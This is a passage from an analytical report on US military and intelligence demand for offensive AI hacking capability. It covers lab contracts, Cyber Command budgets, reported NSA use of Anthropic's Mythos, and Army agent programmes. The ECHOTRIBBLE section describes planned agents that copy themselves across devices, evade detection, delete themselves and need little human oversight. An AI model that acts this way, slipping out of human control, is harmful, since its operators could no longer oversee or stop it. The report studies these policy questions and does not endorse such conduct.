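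The backlog could also be stolen, whatever the motives of those who hold it. The thief would then have thousands of leads on unpatched software, much as the Shadow Brokers had the NSA's tools. Anthropic reduces the danger each time it reports a flaw, but maintainers who receive more reports than they can handle may take months to act.

Anthropic's policy also covers only the flaws Anthropic finds. If an NSA operator uses Mythos to find a flaw, the government's process applies and the company may never hear about it. ChinaTalk usefully describes Glasswing as an attempt to build a private version of the equities process, but Glasswing has no authority over the agencies and no board on which hospitals or foreign users could argue for disclosure.

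The government's own clearing house for flaws, which the June executive order created, brings the two sides closer together. The White House (2026) calls it Gold Eagle and names the Department of War among the bodies that worked on it. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the department helps manage Gold Eagle, which reports flaws to software makers through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. This route is designed for disclosure, but the department, which contains Cyber Command and the NSA, may also learn of flaws before they are patched.

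Intelligence agencies may lose more from Glasswing, Anthropic's work for defenders, than they could gain by asking a lab to withhold a few flaws. *Anthropic Mythos* (2026), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, predicts that mass patching will close holes the agencies have used for years, and that every serious service will rush to find new ones with AI. If so, Anthropic's defensive work increases demand for what it sells to attackers, and it would profit from both even if it reported every flaw the day it found it.

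### What evidence could settle

Some of this disagreement is about facts. One lab's refusal would do little to protect anyone if the NSA could get an equally good model elsewhere, but it would slow the agency down if no substitute existed. Records of past operations could show whether AI agents spread beyond their targets more often than human hackers do, and an independent auditor could check whether a lab had ever delayed a report at an agency's request.

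Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same evidence. The Google employees objected to taking part in war, so learning that a rival would take the contract would not have answered their objection. Two people who agree on how likely criminals are to find the router flaw can still disagree about keeping it, because one may value the navy's secrets more or care less about patients in foreign hospitals. Michael's appeal to trust depends partly on the facts of how the military behaves, but also on a judgement that soldiers and elected officials, rather than a company's staff, should decide which risks are acceptable.

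A lab could supply offensive cyber forces on conditions. For example, it could sell its model to the NSA but publicly promise that no agency may delay or preview the lab's reports of flaws to software makers, and let an outside auditor check that it keeps the promise. This would resolve much of the conflict over flaws the lab finds itself, but the NSA could still use the model to find other flaws and keep them secret.

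## How much defence customers pay

The demand-pull view depends on how much defence customers are worth to a lab, and the public contracts suggest a low figure. In contracts with known values, US defence agencies committed about $11.5 million to four frontier labs, with combined ceilings of just over $800 million. But those contracts are probably only a small part of the labs' defence business, and a lab may also care about money it hopes to earn later or fears losing.

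### The contracts on the public record

The official notice of OpenAI's June 2025 award, copied in the contract database HigherGov, lists a first obligation of $1,999,998. The awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI that followed in July have the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI's (CDAO, 2025). HigherGov (2025) lists the same first obligation for Anthropic, as does EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) for Google.

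The fourth notice names a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase. The text of the notice appears in EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025), and its terms are the same as the others. xAI presumably signed through AIQ Phase, since the CDAO lists xAI among its four winners and does not mention AIQ Phase.

The department awarded four very different companies the same sum, which suggests that it paid each a standard opening amount without estimating what each would build. The awards also provide little evidence about demand for hacking, because the Pentagon did not specify which missions they would support (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

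OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command is smaller, but Cyber Command conducts offensive operations. HigherGov (2025) lists the contract as a one-year agreement for "AI platform training" that began on 16 October 2025, with the full $3.5 million obligated. The government's product code for the agreement covers IT courses, so the money probably paid for teaching staff to use OpenAI's products rather than for training a model.

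In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*, Poulson calls this OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. He also notes that Nakasone, the command's former head, sits on OpenAI's board. Poulson offers no evidence that Nakasone influenced the award, and the official record lists the award as competed.

| Date | Buyer | Supplier | Ceiling | First obligation | Source |
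|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | CDAO | OpenAI | $200 million | $2.0 million | HigherGov |
| July 2025 | CDAO | Anthropic | $200 million | $2.0 million | HigherGov |
| July 2025 | CDAO | Google | $200 million | $2.0 million | EnvZone |
| July 2025 | CDAO | xAI (as AIQ Phase) | $200 million | $2.0 million | EnvZone |
| October 2025 | Cyber Command | OpenAI | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | HigherGov |
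| February 2026 | Defense Department | OpenAI, for classified networks | Not reported | Not reported | The Intercept |
| May 2026 | Defense Department | Seven companies, for classified networks | Not reported | Not reported | Financial Radars |

The figures for the first obligations are now old. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the department agreed an expanded version of the June 2025 contract on 6 February 2026, with the ceiling still at $200 million over two years. The Intercept found that amendments had added new work to the prototype contracts, but the government redacted the descriptions. In late March, Poulson still put the CDAO's obligations to OpenAI at the original $2 million.

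The department has probably committed much more since then, because it now runs these models on its classified networks. Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), a copy of a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, names the seven suppliers as OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI. It describes a move from pilot projects to everyday use but gives no prices, so the contracts that matter most for 2026 have no published value.

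### What Cyber Command has to spend on AI

Budget documents show what an agency plans to spend even when its contracts are hard to find out about. Cyber Command asked for $5 million for a programme called "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026. Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command proposes $5M AI Initiative for 2026 budget* compares this with a research and development portfolio of $1.3 billion, which makes the request about 0.4% of the total. For fiscal 2027 the command asked for $138 million.

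Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* also gives the command's plans for later years. Spending on the programme would fall to $124 million in 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. Plans that far ahead often change, but a lab that relied on these would expect the command to spend about a third as much on the programme in 2030 as in 2027.

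The rise in Cyber Command's request from $5 million for 2026 to $138 million for 2027 is also misleading, because the command had another source of money. In July 2025 Congress passed a tax and spending law that includes $250 million for "the expansion of Cyber Command artificial intelligence lines of effort", according to the text held by the Emerging Technology Observatory. If the command committed most of this one-off sum in 2026, its AI spending would fall in 2027 even if it received the full $138 million.

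Cyber Command may not have spent the money that quickly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the Defense Department for having obligated only half of its money from the 2025 law almost a year later. At that average rate, Cyber Command would have committed about $125 million by summer 2026, though the committee does not give a figure for the command. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* reports that 2026 is the command's first year with dedicated AI funding, which it is using to try out commercial products and build the systems to run them.

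Congress had not approved the $138 million by mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The House Appropriations Committee had passed its defence bill in June, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's version, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a draft for the committee's own use on 15 November. The figure that commentators quote for Cyber Command's AI spending is therefore what the command asked for, and lawmakers may approve more or less.

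### How much of this is for offence

The request for "AI for Cyber Operations" covers four kinds of work: intelligence and surveillance, offensive operations, defensive operations, and shared foundations such as staff training and tools for running models. There is no published sum for any of them. The first and last serve both offence and defence, so even the command might struggle to divide the money neatly between the two. An even four-way split would give offensive operations $34.5 million.

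Even that money would not necessarily reward a lab for hacking skill. The offensive work in the request is developing targets, planning missions and doing both faster, which a model with ordinary reasoning skills could help with. Some of the money will also go to people, data storage and other companies' software. Access to language models at several levels of classification is one item among many in the documents, and a lab would receive only the part that pays for its own model.

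The department's wider cyber budget is much larger, and it is no easier to divide between offence and defence. MeriTalk reports that the department requested nearly $20.5 billion for cyber activities in 2027, up from about $15.1 billion in the 2026 budget. Of the 2027 request, about $12.1 billion is mostly for protecting the department's own systems and suppliers. Another $7.7 billion is for cyberspace operations, including $4.1 billion for Cyber Command. The command's AI request equals only about 3% of that $4.1 billion. "Operations" includes defending networks as well as attacking them, so the $7.7 billion is not a budget for hacking alone.

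One item in the 2025 law explicitly funds offensive cyber capabilities, at Indo-Pacific Command, whose area includes China and North Korea. Defense One's *Pentagon gets millions for cyber in GOP reconciliation act* (2025) lists it at $1 million, but CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported $1 billion. The larger figure seems more likely, because the other cyber items that Defense One lists range from $20 million to $250 million. If that is right, this item alone is seven times the AI request. But offensive operations also need people, equipment and undisclosed security flaws, and the reports do not indicate how much of the money, if any, will buy AI.

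The largest AI request is $4.2 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure". Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* takes the name to mean government-owned data centres and chips. The budget document does not break the sum down or specify which agency would spend it. If Defence Blog is right, most of the money would go to chipmakers and builders. Labs would benefit indirectly, since the department would have more computers to run their models on.

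This money is also far from certain, because all of it depends on a second reconciliation bill, worth $350 billion, and the programme has never been funded before. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the House committee called the reliance on such a bill "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* reports that senators moved nearly $69 billion of the requests that depended on the bill into the regular budget. Their examples are munitions and missile defence, and it is unclear whether they also moved the AI infrastructure request.

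### A few hours of revenue

All these sums are tiny compared with what the labs earn from other customers. Companies often report an annual run rate, which is roughly a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's finance chief said its run rate for 2025 was over $20 billion, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Anthropic's was over $65 billion at the end of July, according to one unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

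| Defence money | Lab's annual run rate | Share | Time the lab takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.5 million (OpenAI's two first obligations) | $20 billion (OpenAI) | 0.03% | 2.4 hours |
| $200 million (one CDAO ceiling, fully spent) | $20 billion (OpenAI) | 1% | 3.7 days |
| $138 million (Cyber Command's AI request) | $65 billion (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 19 hours |

The last two rows overstate a lab's yearly defence revenue, which favours the demand-pull view. The $200 million would be spread over two years, which halves its share of a single year's revenue, and Cyber Command will not give its entire AI programme to one lab.

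The shares also shrink as the labs grow. Breaking Defense calculated in June 2025 that a fully spent award would equal 2% of OpenAI's revenue, then $10 billion a year. By the end of that year, the share was 1%. Anthropic grew faster. Poulson quotes a Financial Times report that its revenue run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in early March 2026. A $200 million contract was about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in early March and 0.3% by July.

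Defence customers could influence training even if they provide a small share of revenue, because a lab deciding whether to add some hacking tasks compares the extra profit with the extra cost. In the earlier hypothetical example, the tasks cost $20 million. OpenAI's $3.5 million Cyber Command contract could not cover that even if all of it were profit. A fully spent CDAO award could cover it five times over at a 50% profit margin, but only if the lab needed the tasks to win the award. That is doubtful, because these contracts cover everything from paperwork to combat.

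The same contract may also matter more to some people inside a lab than to others. OpenAI used its June 2025 award to launch OpenAI for Government, which brought together its work for public bodies such as NASA and the Los Alamos laboratory. A contract that adds little to the company's revenue could be a government team's largest. That team might press for model training that helps it keep the customer, although it would have to compete for computing power with colleagues who bring in far more money.

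### Follow-on work and reputation

The strongest financial case for influence therefore depends on what a defence contract leads to. A successful prototype can lead to a production contract, under which the department buys the finished product on a much larger scale. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, recommended that the department start systematically tracking production contracts that follow prototype OTAs, and the department agreed. GAO's review covered weapon systems, not software, but if the department has not tracked how often prototypes lead to larger orders, a lab can only guess at its chances of getting one.

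Defence work may also help a lab sell to companies. CNA's *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* suggests that large corporate clients often treat sensitive government work as a sign that a supplier is reliable. If a bank chose OpenAI partly because the Pentagon uses it, the sale would add to the value of the Pentagon contract but appear in OpenAI's accounts as ordinary business revenue. Nobody appears to have measured this effect, and it may be slight for companies as well known as Google.

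Cyber Command is trying not to depend on any one supplier, so a lab that wins work this year could lose next year's to a rival with a better model. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the command's chief AI officer, told Axios that it was building systems that let operators switch between models, including free Chinese ones. Easy switching also gives each lab a reason to stay ahead at whatever the command tests, which could strengthen Cyber Command's influence despite its low spending.

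The Senate committee argues that moving defence programmes into one-time funding undercuts the "stable signals" that encourage companies to invest in research and production. The committee was mainly concerned with munitions, for which a company may have to build a factory. Training tasks are cheaper and a lab can reuse them for other customers, so a lab might respond to a weaker signal than a missile maker would. But the same objection applies to the $250 million for Cyber Command, because a lab cannot count on Congress providing it again.

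### What a blacklisting could cost

A lab can also lose much more from a dispute with the Pentagon than it earns from its contracts there. In March 2026, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for classified networks, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from defence work. Anthropic sued on 9 March. It claimed in its complaint that "hundreds of millions of dollars" were at risk in the near term and that agencies were already cancelling contracts (Fortune, 2026).

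Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, estimated in court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone was at risk. He also estimated that the government's actions could cost Anthropic "multiple billions" that year across the whole business (quoted in The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*).

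The larger estimate includes customers who were not buying anything for the military. Hegseth had claimed that defence contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. According to Fortune, most legal experts thought the law did not support this, and Anthropic argued that the formal designation covered only work on defence contracts. But a company that sells to the Pentagon might still drop Anthropic to avoid a dispute of its own. Rao's estimate allowed for how likely each customer was to take the broadest reading of the designation.

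Anthropic's lawyer told the judge that more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about continuing, and that a financial company had paused talks on a $50 million contract, ArcaMax reports. That contract was worth 25 times what the CDAO had obligated to Anthropic at signing. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports that a Justice Department lawyer declined to rule out further government action before the next hearing, so the uncertainty was likely to last.

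To see how much such a threat might weigh, suppose "multiple billions" means $2 billion and that half of it would have been profit. A lab that sees a 10% chance of the same treatment faces an expected loss of

0.10 × $2 billion × 0.50 = $100 million,

which equals the profit on a fully spent $200 million contract at the same margin. The lab would have reason to avoid a quarrel with the Pentagon even if the Pentagon never bought anything.

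Anthropic made these estimates while trying to persuade a judge that it faced serious harm. Its run rate also more than tripled between early March and the end of July, which makes the harm hard to detect, though it might have grown faster without the dispute. The Intercept reports that a federal judge overturned the designation in August, so the full loss may not have had time to appear. Another lab could see these events either as a warning or as evidence that a popular company can survive a blacklisting.

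The threat probably affects contract terms more than it affects training, because a lab that wants to avoid Anthropic's treatment can accept the Pentagon's terms. Training a model to hack would help only if the skill made the lab too useful to exclude. Senior NSA officials seem to have thought Mythos was that useful.

### What the ledger misses

Rao's lower estimate suggests that the public contracts cover very little of Anthropic's Pentagon business. The CDAO obligated $2 million to Anthropic at signing and could spend at most $200 million over two years. Yet by Rao's estimate, the company had hundreds of millions of dollars of Pentagon-related revenue at risk in 2026 alone. It may have been counting on contracts it had not yet signed, but more probably much of the revenue came through other companies.

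The estimate of "hundreds of millions" could mean anything from $200 million to $900 million, or between 1% and 5% of Anthropic's run rate in early March. Business with the Pentagon could therefore be a hundred times larger than the first obligation and still be a small part of the company's revenue. The other labs may be quite different, because Anthropic had a head start on classified networks.

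Some of the hidden business goes through cloud companies. An agency can buy access to a lab's model as part of a larger order for computing, and only the cloud company then appears in the public record. For example, if a base pays Amazon $10 million for computing and spends $400,000 of it on a lab's model, the lab receives defence money but is not named in the contract. *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (Washington Technology, 2025) reports that Microsoft had approval to offer OpenAI's models at the highest level of classification months before OpenAI won its own Pentagon award. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to sell to defence agencies through Amazon as well.

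Contractors similarly hide labs' defence business. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to classified military systems through Amazon and Palantir, a data-analysis company. Poulson reports that Claude supported the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, during the war with Iran. The Pentagon paid Palantir for Maven, but any payment from Palantir to Anthropic was a private transaction. A small contractor could also build hacking tools on a lab's model and pay the lab's ordinary commercial rates, and the lab might not know that it had a defence customer.

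Spending by intelligence agencies is even harder to trace, because most of their budgets are classified. The public request for cyberspace operations leaves $3.6 billion for the armed services and bodies such as the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, but MeriTalk gives no separate figure for either agency. The NSA reportedly uses Mythos, but the amount it pays is not public. This is a serious gap, because the NSA has more use for hacking skill than the CDAO does.

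Even unclassified contracts have become harder to find. USASpending.gov, the government's main public website for spending, leaves out OTAs. For years researchers used another database, the Federal Procurement Data System, but Poulson reports that its website began redirecting visitors to SAM.gov in late February 2026. SAM.gov requires an account to view the contracts and restricts automated searches, so checking everything a lab has sold is slow. The older system's automated interface still worked when Poulson wrote.

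OpenAI's Cyber Command contract is an example of this effect. It was in the official data from October 2025, but five months later Poulson found almost no discussion of it, apart from a LinkedIn post by a company that analyses procurement. Meanwhile, many articles had repeated the $200 million ceiling of OpenAI's other contract.

The records can also be wrong. Ronald Lovelace, a security researcher, inserted two fake $1 payments to OpenAI into official databases to expose a weakness, and Poulson had earlier found an invented $1 billion payment from Palantir to itself. Both cases involved subawards, the payments that a main contractor reports making to others. Subaward records are one of the few public sources in which contractors' payments to labs might appear.

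### Figures that would settle the size of the incentive

The department could fill several of these gaps without revealing any operation. It could publish what it has obligated so far under each of the four CDAO contracts and the value of the classified-network agreements. Cyber Command could report how much of its AI money goes to language models and which companies receive it. Publishing the split between offence and defence would be more sensitive, but even a range would help. If offence received $5 million, the demand-pull view would be hard to defend for this programme, while $100 million would be enough for several labs to compete over.

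The labs know more than the government about sales through other companies when they can identify the final customer. Anthropic's planned stock-market listing may not make this information public. US accounting rules require a company to disclose any single customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue, and Rao estimates that the Pentagon's share is well below that. Investors would have to ask for the figure, or Congress would have to require it.

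Past revenue would still not show how much a lab expected to earn when it chose its training tasks. The most useful document would be the internal forecast behind a decision to train a model on hacking, because it would show whether the lab expected enough profit from banks and software companies to go ahead without defence customers.

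## What US defence agencies do with the models

Officers' speeches, agencies' documents for suppliers, and accounts given to reporters are better evidence of what an agency does with a model than contracts, which seldom reveal it. An officer who describes a programme in public is accountable for the description. A published requirement shows what an agency wants, but not whether it gets it. A leaked document is nearly as useful if it is genuine. Anonymous sources sometimes reveal things that no official would admit, but readers can't judge how much those sources saw or why they talked.

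Agencies also disclose defensive uses far more readily than offensive ones. If a command ran ten defensive AI projects and ten offensive ones, but disclosed eight of the defensive projects and only one of the offensive ones, outsiders would count eight times as many defensive projects as offensive ones. Public evidence of offensive use is therefore likely to be thin even if such use is common.

### The NSA gets Mythos

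In April 2026 two people told Axios that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, although the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, was trying to cut Anthropic off. One of them said that other parts of the Pentagon were using the model too. Anthropic had named only 12 of the organisations in its restricted release, and one source said the NSA was among the unnamed ones. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

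Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with the model. Most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws, and the NSA had an obvious reason to do the same, since it protects the government's most sensitive systems. Curry (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* that the agency reportedly began by looking for flaws in its own systems, then in Microsoft's, and then started exploring offensive operations.

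The NSA's work on Microsoft's systems is hard to classify as offensive or defensive. American agencies and many foreign ministries rely on Microsoft products, so a new flaw in them is useful for both of the NSA's missions, securing US systems and gathering foreign intelligence. Knowing whether the agency told Microsoft what it found would help, but nobody has reported this.

### What Mythos did to classified networks

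In June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that General Rudd, the head of the NSA, had told him the model needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". The Economist cited the remark, prompting much online speculation that the newest models were far more dangerous than people had thought.

Defense One reported that the magazine's defence editor later posted that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was an exercise in which the NSA's red teams tested internal networks.

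The correction makes clear that nobody had lost control of a model and no outsider had entered a classified network. Its effect on the result is less clear. Even with the official's explanation, it is still unclear how many networks the red teams got into, how quickly they did so, how much access they gave the model at the start, and whether anyone was defending the networks. Starting access and defences matter a great deal, as in the British tests where Mythos Preview began with a foothold and faced no defenders.

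Neither version comes from Rudd himself. One is a named senator's memory of a private conversation and the other is an anonymous official's explanation, passed on by a journalist. Both have the NSA using Mythos against American networks, so the defensive use is fairly well established even though the claim that made it famous is not. (The red teams soon lost the model because of the June export order.)

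### Six engineers and a report of offensive use

The Financial Times reported in early June that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency. The engineers were there to guide the agency's use of the model and customise it for specific applications, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

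*Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the account to two people familiar with the arrangement. They said the model would be useful against countries such as China or Iran, which does not establish that the NSA has used it against them. The report left unclear whether the engineers were helping with live operations, and TechSpot adds that it was also unclear whether Mythos was part of any active campaign.

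These gaps matter because "offensive use" covers very different activities. The NSA might ask Mythos to search a widely used program for flaws that the agency's hackers will later exploit by hand, or to write the exploit as well. It might also let the model move through a foreign ministry's network on its own while an operator watches. The model takes part in a break-in only in the last case, but a reporter could fairly call all three offensive.

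The engineers' role depends on which of these the NSA is doing. An engineer who helps the agency search a program for flaws does much the same work as one who helps a bank. One who helps the model get past an obstacle inside a foreign network takes part in the operation. An engineer might also only connect the model to the agency's software and never learn how the agency uses the model. In any of these roles, the engineers may bring back lessons that affect later training, though the report contained nothing on that.

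At least eight other outlets retold the story, which can make it look better confirmed than it is. Some also made its claims sound more certain. The full headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* also names China and Iran as the targets, but the article says only that the NSA could use Mythos to break into networks there. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, attributes the claim to a report. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) treats even the use of Mythos in offensive missions as unconfirmed.

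Officials described to The Philadelphia Inquirer tests of Mythos's ability to enter protected foreign networks. These tests also support the claim that the NSA is interested in offensive use, but a test may come long before an operation. Project Glasswing is for defensive work, so offensive use would presumably need a separate agreement. One of Defense One's sources mentioned earlier arrangements, which suggests that a separate agreement existed, but it could equally have covered evaluation or more defensive work.

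Punto Informatico's *NSA usa Claude Mythos per attacchi informatici* also cites a person close to Anthropic, who argued that the best way to build a good defence is to build a good attack, and that if nobody uses Mythos to create attacking agents, adversaries will find a way to do it. The reference to attacking agents is more specific than a general interest in software flaws, although red teams also need such agents. The same article cites a late-May New York Times report that the government was buying AI chips to give the NSA more computing power for its spying tools. Chips can run a model for any purpose, so the purchase is weak evidence of how the NSA uses Mythos.

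On this evidence, the NSA has probably at least tried Mythos for offensive work, but it is much less certain that the agency has used it in a live operation against a foreign network.

### Models for the most secret networks

Military hackers' target lists, intercepted messages and plans are on classified networks, so a model that runs only on unclassified computers is of limited use to them. Rudd set up a joint task force of Cyber Command and the NSA to address this, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which summarises a Politico report. The task force is meant to work out how the two organisations can safely run models from OpenAI, Google and other companies on networks with the highest classification. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical expertise.

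Politico relied on three anonymous people and their description of an internal email from Rudd. They said the immediate reason for the task force was the arrival of models that can find flaws faster than the best human hackers. That ability could worry defenders and interest attackers, and the task force serves organisations that do both kinds of work. Charles Moore, a retired general and former deputy commander of Cyber Command, told Politico on the record that AI tools were becoming essential for offensive and defensive operations, but he was describing the general need, not what the task force would do.

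The task force could make offensive use easier even if it was not set up for that purpose. Once a model runs on a top-secret network, an offensive operator can give it details of a real target. An analyst on the same network can give it intercepted emails to translate, and a defender can give it security logs. Approval to run the model there would not show which of these people uses it most.

Brigadier General Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Axios in the spring that his job is to bring AI into both offensive and defensive operations. That includes using models to speed up operations and process large volumes of intelligence. His remarks are the clearest public statement from a named official that the command wants language models for attack as well as defence. He did not describe any operation that had used one.

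Novotny also discussed a hypothetical case in which "we train a model to go hack an entire country". He said the military would know about the hospitals and schools in advance and would apply its existing rules. The remark does not show that such a model exists or that the command has ordered one. He added that the command was testing different levels of human oversight but would never release a tool that no human controlled.

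Novotny also said the command's operators were already "very well set" for what they needed. At the time, the White House was still negotiating over wider government access to Mythos. Cyber Command may therefore have felt less dependent on that model than the NSA did.

Cyber Command's plan to let operators switch between models would make it harder to trace how each model is used. For example, a team might use an OpenAI model to summarise documents about a target, then use a Chinese model with downloadable weights to write code on an isolated machine. OpenAI would know that Cyber Command was a customer but not whether its model had played a part in an attack, and the Chinese company would not know that the command was using its model.

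### Army agents that patrol the Army's network

Army Cyber Command has been more open than the NSA about its AI projects, most of which protect the Army's own systems. In August 2025 its commander at the time, Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, described about a dozen of them. One, GHOSTCREW, predicts how an attack might unfold and recommends responses to red teams, which make the decisions. Another, Panoptic Junction, monitors Army systems for intruders. Its prototype detected 87% of malicious activity, according to FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025), but that figure is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms.

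By June 2026 soldiers could also question the Army's main store of network data in ordinary English. *Speed as a Weapon*, an official Army article (Garrett, 2026), describes two tools, NimbusAI and GuardianGPT, that turn the data into a briefing for commanders. It quotes a captain as saying the tools let soldiers engage intruders "in a far more lethal manner". He was talking about intruders on American networks, so his wording does not indicate offensive work.

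Task Force Lexington is more ambitious. Army Cyber Command set it up in April 2026, with about eight to ten people, to create agents that do the jobs of human cyber staff. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who now leads the command, revealed it in August. By then it was running 17 teams of agents that searched the Pentagon's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026). Others had taken on red-team roles. Eubank said the first agents took only about 45 days to create and train.

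The agents practise in a sealed test environment before they work on the Army's part of the network. Lawrence (2026) reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that by October the task force had mapped out a Cyber Protection Team, a type of unit that defends military networks, made up of agents. Humans check the agents' work and retrain them after mistakes. Eubank said that no agent had strayed from its task so far, and that the command would gradually loosen the restrictions on them.

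A governance board within US Army Cyber Command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, but for now a human oversees all of the work. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, quotes Eubank's claim that an agent can do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Eubank did not say what the work was or who had checked the result, so his claim is weak evidence of the agents' skill.

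Lexington's known work is defensive, but Eubank does not limit it to defence. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports him saying that the command was applying its agents to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network". The roles the task force has built include exploitation analysts, who in the military usually find ways into a target's network. Eubank has not described any of these agents attacking a foreign system.

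Eubank told DefenseScoop that the command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of the price of tokens, the units of text by which labs charge. This is plausible, since agents that search a network all day process a lot of text. He also wanted to show that his staff could do the work without the larger companies. Because of this choice, the best-documented agents at any American hacking command bring the frontier labs little or no business.

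The Army buys some of its defensive agents from industry. In April it held an exercise at the Pentagon with 14 senior cybersecurity executives, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). In August it asked for bids for Project Griffin, a pilot for agents that read data from the Army's network sensors and respond to an intrusion faster than a person could. More than 100 companies applied. The Army cut the list to ten and then chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, which will share $2.6 million, according to Harper's *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (October 2026).

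Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said Project Griffin's tools would "detect, divert and deceive" attackers and support "network defense and disruption". Disruption could mean interfering with an attacker's own computers, but ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* otherwise describes an entirely defensive purpose. The announcement doesn't mention any frontier lab, but one could still earn money from the pilot because Amazon sells other companies' models through its cloud.

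### ECHOTRIBBLE

The clearest documentary evidence of American demand for offensive AI agents comes from an Army programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. Army Cyber Command and its technology centre set the requirements, and the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a non-profit in Augusta, Georgia, deals with potential contractors. The government posted a notice asking for proposals in July 2026, and the non-profit put its event page, slides and a summary on its website.

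These public documents describe software that moves through computer systems by itself, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". It is meant to need little human oversight and to work on networks with no internet connection. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an example from the slides in which the software arrives on one laptop and copies itself to other devices nearby. Defenders normally have access to their own devices already, so the example makes more sense as an attack.

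For *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026), published in The Intercept, Biddle obtained a document in which the Army answered companies' questions and described the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or permanently. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), the agents should avoid notice and remove themselves when they have finished. Other outlets have not published the document, so the evidence that the Army prioritises offence comes from The Intercept's copy alone. The rest of The Intercept's account agrees with the public files.

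ECHOTRIBBLE shows what the Army wants rather than what it has. Companies submitted 65 proposals, five companies presented in early October, and an assessment team picked one on 8 October. The centre has not named the winner. A statement of work and a contract were still to follow. The slides gave a prototype date of about 23 November, some six months after the start of work. If the six months began with the contract, the prototype would not arrive until spring 2027. Help Net Security reported in October that nobody outside knew of a working version.

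Neither the public files nor The Intercept's report names a frontier lab's model as part of the programme. The report mentions Anthropic's Claude, but only as an example of the language models that AI agents often run on. The 43 people at the Army's June event came from 29 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Dakota State University and an Air Force cyber squadron. Amazon sells Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but its presence at the event is very weak evidence that either company is involved.

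Frontier models also fit these requirements poorly. They run on racks of specialised chips in data centres, which an agent inside an isolated network can't contact, and this agent is supposed to communicate as little as possible anyway. It would have to carry a model small enough to run on a tablet or an ordinary computer, or follow steps prepared in advance. Google and OpenAI publish small models that anybody can download, but a contractor could just as easily choose another company's. A frontier lab is more likely to contribute during development, if the contractor uses its model to write and test the software.

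The demand for little human oversight seems to conflict with the generals' statements, but they can be reconciled. Eubank insists that a human oversees all of his agents' current work, but ECHOTRIBBLE does not exist yet. Novotny ruled out tools that act with no human control, and operators could keep some control by setting conditions beforehand for what an agent may attack. An officer who approves only those conditions still has less control than one who approves each step, particularly if the agent later finds something unexpected and cannot report it.

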